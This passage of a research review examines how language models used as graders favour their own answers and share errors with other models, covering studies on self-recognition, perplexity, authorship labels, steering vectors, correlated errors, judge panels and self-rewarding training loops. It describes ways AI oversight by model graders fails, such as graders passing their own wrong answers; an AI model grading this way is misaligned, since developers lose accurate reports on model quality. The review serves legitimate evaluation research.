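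The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own text. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relation was roughly linear. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels in two texts, followed the same relation.

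Better summaries don't seem to explain the stronger preference after fine-tuning, because graders preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to the originals only 46% of the time. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own label. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and that their use of "self" doesn't imply that a model has any concept of itself.

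### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. A language model writes by choosing words it considers likely, so its own text is usually easy for it to predict. A grader that rewards predictable text will favour its own answers, but it will also favour similar text by anyone else. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity:

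perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | earlier words))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gives each word. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

They first measured the bias itself, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed models:

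bias = P(grader picks its own answer | the person preferred it) − P(grader picks the other answer | the person preferred that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or about 42.5%. The bias is the difference between the two rates, 0.52, which was the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the eight had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

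GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias, because GPT-4 was much better than most of its opponents. If people voted for the worse answer 5% of the time, about 100 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. GPT-4 would seem biased whenever it correctly disagreed with those mistaken votes.

To test the familiarity explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six graders they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the grader had written the predictable answer itself. But they could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

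Newer evidence fits the recognition explanation better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to how well a model recognised its own answers, and to the length of those answers, than to perplexity.

### Deserved and harmful preference

A strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better. With summaries, it is hard to tell how much of the preference is due to quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with verifiable answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and programming tasks checked by running the code. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

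To separate the two kinds of preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right:

deserved share = (times the grader chose its own answer and was right) / (times it chose its own answer)

harmful rate = (times the grader chose its own wrong answer) / (pairs in which its own answer was wrong and the other was right)

| Grader | Maths: deserved share | Maths: harmful rate | MMLU: deserved share | MMLU: harmful rate |
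|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 30% | 61% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 34% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 57% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 86% | 84% | 74% |

The stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. They were also better graders overall, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how accurately a model did a task and how accurately it graded it. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to choose its wrong answer over a right one. This pattern was weaker for code.

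The 86% for Qwen2.5 72B is less alarming than it looks. It averages seven rates, one per opponent, and five of them were exactly 100%. Qwen rarely fails a maths problem that a much weaker model solves, so those five rates probably rest on a few cases each. Against GPT-4o, its harmful rate was 53%.

The problems a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard problems are difficult to grade. A model that can't solve a problem might accept any plausible wrong answer. Its harmful rate would then be high even if it had no preference for its own work.

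### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the grader's answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model, and did the following:

1. They had the grader compare its own answer with the reference answer and recorded the probability that it chose its own.
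2. They found a third model whose answer was also worse than the reference.
3. They had the grader compare that answer with the same reference answer.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

If several other models had also failed the question, the researchers used all of their answers and took the average. The result is the grader's surplus preference for its own work:

surplus = average of [P(grader chooses its own worse answer) − P(grader chooses another model's worse answer)]

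Suppose model A grades its own answers against B's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time. A is right on 60 questions and B on 40. A chooses its own answer 70 times, and 54 of those choices are correct. Only the other 16 are harmful, though 70 would look like a strong bias to someone expecting an even split. On the 40 questions that A got wrong, the researcher then replaces A's answer with a wrong one from model C, and A chooses C's answer 14 times.

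| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A chooses its own answer | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| A chooses its own answer more often than it is right | 70% − 60% = 10 points |
| A chooses its own wrong answer over B's right one | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| A chooses C's wrong answer over B's right one | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Surplus for A's own wrong answers | 40% − 35% = 5 points |

The 10-point figure is the difference between two kinds of error. A gives itself 16 points it didn't earn, but also fails to choose its own answer on 6 of the 60 questions it got right. Only 2 of the 70 choices remain as evidence that A favours its own work.

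Roytburg et al. repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

| Grader and task | Chose its own worse answer | Surplus (percentage points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
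| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The 10.4% average understates the problem for some of the stronger models, because a grader with a negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets graders that still show a bias. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B kept about a third of their original effect.

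On the summarisation tasks where this research began, GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. I would not take this as evidence that GPT-4 underrates its own summaries.

The replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so a summary could be worse than the reference and still be better than GPT-4's. Across all the experiments, graders and the models that replaced them had similar success rates, with a correlation of 0.85, but their summaries could still have differed in quality in this comparison.

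A grader might also choose its own wrong answer because it still believes the conclusion. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were noisier but mostly in the same direction as before.

How much the control matters depends on what the grader is for. The surplus matters when a developer is comparing two models, because it tilts the result towards the grader's own answers, but the whole harmful rate matters when the developer wants to know whether an answer is correct. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong MMLU answers 62% of the time, and all of those choices are grading errors, even though it would have chosen another model's wrong answers about 43% of the time.

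### Newer models and yes/no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 graders, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. For code, each criterion was a test the program had to pass. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5's ratio on code was 20, even though it was the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A grader can have a high ratio without making many mistakes if it almost never passes other models' bad code. For example, a grader that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

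To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 favours code because it recognises the code. The bugs left in a model's program are the ones the model failed to notice while writing, and it may miss them again while grading. Roytburg and colleagues did not test GPT-5 as a grader, so nobody knows how much their control would reduce its ratio.

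The effect was much weaker on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, but only two results were statistically significant.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. A gap of that size could change the order of the best models on a leaderboard. But HealthBench has no answer key, so GPT-5 may have been right about some answers that the panel misjudged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not grading its own answers, also scored GPT-5 about 2 points higher than the panel did.

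### Hiding authorship

The simplest remedy is to hide from the grader who wrote the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how ten current models respond to labels identifying an answer's author. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. The models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality. Because the models only chose from a list, the selections carried no trace of their writing style.

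Without labels, some graders seemed biased for or against their own selections. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', while a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 lower. But other graders also gave Kimi's selections high scores. The researchers used a regression to separate the quality of the selections from the harshness of the graders, and excluded two graders that scored almost everything alike. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

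They next matched selections that a grader had scored almost equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Graders scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the grader's own than when they were labelled as another model's, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. All ten models showed the effect. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. In a smaller test on research proposals, labelling a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score.

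Removing labels is therefore worth doing, and it takes little effort. It may not be enough for ordinary text, because a grader can sometimes recognise its own style, as GPT-4 did with its summaries. Chae and colleagues deliberately removed style from their experiment, so they could not test this.

### Longer reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. These are the harmful rates for Qwen2.5 32B and for a model that DeepSeek had built from it to reason at length:

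| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| MMLU | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Code | 50% | 30% | 5% |

The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is fairer than the one with long reasoning, because the same model does the grading in both cases. The long-reasoning grader is a different model judging its own answers, which are also different, so longer reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

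Reasoning seems to help graders notice errors in general more reliably than it removes favouritism. With Roytburg and colleagues' control in place, the surplus for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU was 23.3 points without reasoning and 9.7 with it. But for Qwen2.5 14B on maths, the surplus rose from −2.8 to 18.4 with reasoning, although the −2.8 came from only 28 examples. Pombal and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

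### A different grader

Having a different model grade the answers removes self-preference in the strict sense, though the new grader may still favour models similar to itself. It also has to be good at the task. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model answers the questions before letting it grade other models' answers, since the two abilities are closely related.

Another option is to use a panel of graders. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five graders from different model families by majority vote. On simple instructions, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though it still showed some. Choosing accurate graders helped more than choosing graders from many families.

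### Steering internal activations

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better. In one method, the researchers took Llama's average activations when its verdict was unbiased, subtracted the average when it was biased, and added the difference, called a steering vector, to its activations while it graded. In a second method, they found the vector by optimisation.

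Both methods reversed 97% of the undeserved choices when the prompt didn't reveal authorship. A prompt warning Llama about self-preference reversed none. But steering also reversed many verdicts that had been correct:

| Method | Undeserved choices of its own summary reversed | Deserved choices of its own summary reversed | Correct choices of the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
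| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The first method comes close to making Llama vote against itself regardless of how good its summary is. With 100 cases of each kind, it would correct 97 verdicts and spoil 110. The optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. Fine-tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19, so it is the only one of the three that would make the grader more accurate. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that the model may represent deserved and undeserved self-preference differently, in which case a single vector can't correct one without disturbing the other.

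## Models that share the errors they are meant to catch

A developer can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the grader, but the new grader may get the same items wrong. It then approves the mistakes, and nobody has a reason to check those items again. A second model therefore helps only on items that it gets right and the first model gets wrong.

### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study what they call false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim and neither raises an objection. Its frequency depends on three numbers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

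ρ = [P(both accept) − p₁p₂] / [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))]

Rearranging this gives the rate of false agreement:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap two unrelated models would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from making similar mistakes.

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.30 and 0.218, so every 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points to the share of false claims that both accept. A correlation of 0.3 raises that share to about 2.5%. The share can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. It reaches 5% at a correlation of only 0.69, since models with different error rates can't have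 perfectly correlated errors.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept, per 1,000 | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0% |

The accuracy of the two models is the same in every row, so testing each one separately would never reveal the tenfold difference.

### Higher marks for similar models

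To measure how alike two models are, one can't just count how often they agree, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_o − c_e) / (1 − c_e)

On a multiple-choice question, c_o is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. c_e is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two and whose wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so c_e is 0.653. If they agree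 on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers to the same question as disagreement. This suits the study of graders, because a grader is more likely to reject a wrong answer that differs from its own.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Each of the 39 answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free response. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free responses right or wrong without an answer key. They tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had the higher multiple-choice accuracy,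 51% to 41%.

Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which could explain much of the 0.84 correlation. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, though generally weaker for larger judges. So excluding a judge from its own leaderboard doesn't make it fair. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

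Even a judge that favours no model will, without an answer key, pass a wrong answer whenever it would give the same answer itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Soboroff warned of this ceiling in search evaluation.

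### Companies, accuracy and hard questions

Kim and colleagues also studied what makes two models' errors alike. They measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, called Helm. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

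On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture of many models is secret, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy made a much bigger difference on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models do. A developer who picks the two strongest models from rival companies may therefore get a pair whose errors are more alike than those of two mediocre models from the same company.

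Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that a student model trained on another model's labels improved more when its errors differed from that model's.

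Faulty answer keys could produce some of this effect. If the key to a question is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, while two weak models will often give different wrong answers.

Hard questions could produce more of the excess correlation between models' errors. Suppose two models never fail the easy half of a test and each independently fails 20% of the hard half. Each is wrong on 10% of the whole test, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would fail the same 1% of questions. But both fail 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of the test. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, tested how much this matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty and each language model its own ability, then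 looked for any remaining correlation. On the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, however, had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and had concluded that difficulty was not an important factor.

Jo and colleagues demonstrate a limitation of the new result. The statistical model infers how hard questions are from which ones the language models get wrong. When the researchers fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost independent, because it treated any blind spot they shared as a set of very hard questions. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that some of the similarity on the leaderboard with the most varied models comes from shared origins, but they could not tell whether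 the same was true on Helm.

This dispute matters because the remedy depends on the cause, even though a shared error gets through either way. If two graders fail together because they had similar training, a model with different training should help. If they fail together because the items are hard, the developer needs a more capable grader, or one with information the others lack, such as the result of running the code.

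### Correlated forecasts and estimates

Models can also err in the same direction when they estimate numbers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

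That figure overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two forecasters guessed at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, independently of each other and of events, their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, when half the questions resolved as yes. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but those numbers come from earlier research and are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

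All three models in the study overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 points on average, which is a better sign of shared error. Averaging the three forecasts would still give a result 11 points too high.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles the problem of a shared true value more carefully. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their average errors on each item correlated at 0.83. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme items and removed the tendency of errors to change with the size of the true answer. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

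### A check that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and a developer who knew that would have little need for graders. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure some false agreement without labels. They give both models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same error.

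Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The check finds these 6 contradictions, so it proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip, their verdicts are consistent and can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels.

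They tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The claims came from five datasets, covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and film reviews. That made 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. The consistency check left out the misconceptions dataset because its claims had no natural opposites.

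The researchers got two verdicts from each model on whether a claim was true. One was the model's own answer. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to predict the claim's truth from the model's internal activations. The models' own answers leaned heavily towards yes, which led to a false agreement rate of 30.2%. The rate fell to 13.3% when the researchers raised the threshold so that each model accepted only as many claims as its probe did. The probes' rate was 9.1%.

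Probes that read two models' activations did not give more independent verdicts than the models' adjusted answers, even though activations might reveal knowledge the models don't express. The probes' errors correlated at 0.28 and the adjusted answers' errors at 0.25. Nearly all the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate.

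With the adjusted thresholds, the consistency check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. Before the adjustment, the range was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, but these figures were inflated because a model that tends to answer yes will often accept both a claim and its opposite. The check caught 5% to 77% of the shared errors for the probes, which seldom contradicted themselves because they had learned from both claims in each pair.

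So the check is least useful for consistent graders, which are the ones a developer would most want to use. It can prove that two graders share errors, but a low result doesn't show that they share few. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no unlabelled data could show this without further assumptions, because if the true and false labels were swapped, two graders that had both been right would both be wrong, with the same verdicts as before. The check also depends on the claims in each pair being real opposites. If both are true, the check will count a grader that correctly accepts both as making an error.

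### Using another company's model

The usual advice is to choose a grader from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two types of probe. Across all pairs, choosing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the second. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

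Part of the reason was that two of the five families contained a single model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families and split false agreement into its two terms:

| | Same family, probe 1 | Different families, probe 1 | Same family, probe 2 | Different families, probe 2 |
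|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Overlap added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The errors were only slightly less correlated across model families, and correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The remaining one-point gain with the first probe disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar size.

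The formula shows why making the second model more accurate often helps more than making its errors less correlated with the first's. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, so both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, at a correlation of 0.30, lowers that rate to 8.8%. Replacing it with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, at the original correlation, lowers the rate to 6.3%.

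Choosing models only because their errors differ can make things worse. On the simple facts, the pair with the least correlated errors had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. On reading comprehension, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. In both cases, the least correlated pair contained weaker models. False agreement ranged from about 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer can gain far more by testing particular pairs than by following a rule about model families.

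In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) also found that models' errors correlate slightly more within a family than across families. The study compared 15 current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of general tests, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

The strongest evidence for the usual advice comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which models checked their own and each other's answers to problems in maths, logic, science and general knowledge. The researchers measured a checker's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and the answers its checker accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 points. Checkers from other families gave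 the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Even among pairs from different families, the more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

Some of that advantage may come from differences in the strength of the models being checked. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were the strongest families in the study, so a Qwen3 checker usually checked weaker models when it worked outside its family. Weaker models leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes are probably easier to spot.

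But Lu and colleagues did test the case that matters most for grading, in which one model judges another's work. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written, and they point out that errors may correlate more when one model judges the other's output. They also used probes to compare families, whereas most developers read a grader's written verdict, often produced after long reasoning. If two graders were equally accurate, I would still choose the one from another family, but I would not choose a less accurate grader for that reason alone or treat the difference in company as evidence that the errors are independent.

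### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer can replace a single grader with a panel and take a majority vote. If nine graders were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Correlated errors reduce this advantage, and a standard formula from survey statistics estimates the reduction.

Suppose each of n graders makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The variance of their average error is

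σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent graders it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that would be equally reliable:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine graders with an average correlation (r) of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent graders (9/4.52). Adding more graders with the same average correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3 here.

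| Average correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 100 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. In the main test, the models had to decide whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation there was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes.

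The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main test, while a simulation of independent votes with the same individual error rates reached 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On RewardBench the best model beat the panel, 95.5% to 92.7%, and it also won on Kohli's other two datasets. Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best model, so a developer without labels could not be sure of picking it. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly improved the panel's accuracy.

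Choosing one model from each family did not help either: the resulting panel of seven models was worth 1.9 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs each had models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

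The sentence test probably exaggerates the problem. It treats the label that most of 100 people chose as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If all nine models choose a reasonable minority reading, the test counts that as a shared error. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Panels of ten people, simulated from the same human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets of this kind.

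A panel with few effective votes can still outperform each of its judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found this with a panel of 21 judges, some of which used the same model family with different prompts. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth about 2.6 votes. Family mattered more here, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli's panel may have done worse partly because its weaker members outvoted a few that were clearly better.

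The average correlation also doesn't show how often all the graders are wrong at once. Suppose three graders are each wrong on half the items, with no correlation between any two of them. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together on 12.5% of items. But every pair would also be uncorrelated if the number of graders wrong on each item were always even (zero or two), in which case all three would never be wrong together, or always odd (one or three), in which case they would all be wrong on 25% of items.

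Chen measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 maths problems, every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. A statistical estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those failures could reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic marking, which Chen had already corrected once. The same limit applies to separate pieces of evidence that an AI system is safe, if a single flaw could undermine them all.

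### Checking unanimous verdicts

Many grading systems accept an item when all the graders agree and send only disagreements to people. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was far from proof that a grade was right, though the panel did worse on the other items, getting 37% of them wrong.

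A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed an exercise in which students had models answer hard science questions 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would do better on these questions. In a smaller check, Claude and GPT models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

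People therefore need to review some of the items on which graders agree, and they can find more errors by choosing items with low confidence than by choosing at random. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. In the tenth with the lowest confidence, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. They also trained a detector on labelled examples of shared errors. It worked well on the dataset it was trained on but much less well on others, where the confidence ranking worked better.

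To estimate how many errors two graders share, a developer needs labelled items from the task itself, and more of them than an ordinary accuracy check requires. Suppose one grader misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%. Out of 200 known errors, both should miss about one if their misses are independent, and about five if their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Chance could easily obscure that difference. With 1,000 known errors, the expected numbers are 5 and 25.

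## Graders trained on the grades of earlier models

When a developer trains a grader on the grades of earlier models, the new grader can learn their errors. Suppose model A grades some answers, the developer trains model B on those grades, and B then grades the answers of model C. A's mistakes can now affect C, although A never graded C's answers. Comparing B's verdicts with A's would not reveal the mistakes B learned, because both graders make them. AI companies have used versions of this process since 2022.

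### The early loops

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human labels on harmful answers with labels from a model, though people still labelled which answers were helpful. The model read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better followed a written principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train a chatbot. The chatbot became less harmful without becoming evasive, but with too much training it became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies.

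In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 paper from Meta, a version of Llama 2 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them itself out of 5. Meta trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, then repeated the process with the new model. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain. Meta ran no more rounds, but a follow-up paper called Meta-Rewarding said that such loops level off quickly because they improve a model's answers more than its judging.

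Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, also from 2024, trained a grader on its own judgements. A model answered a prompt, then a slightly altered version of it. The second answer should be a worse reply to the original prompt, so Meta could label the first as better without human annotators. It trained the grader only on the judgements that preferred the first answer. Several rounds of training raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%, though later rounds added less than the first.

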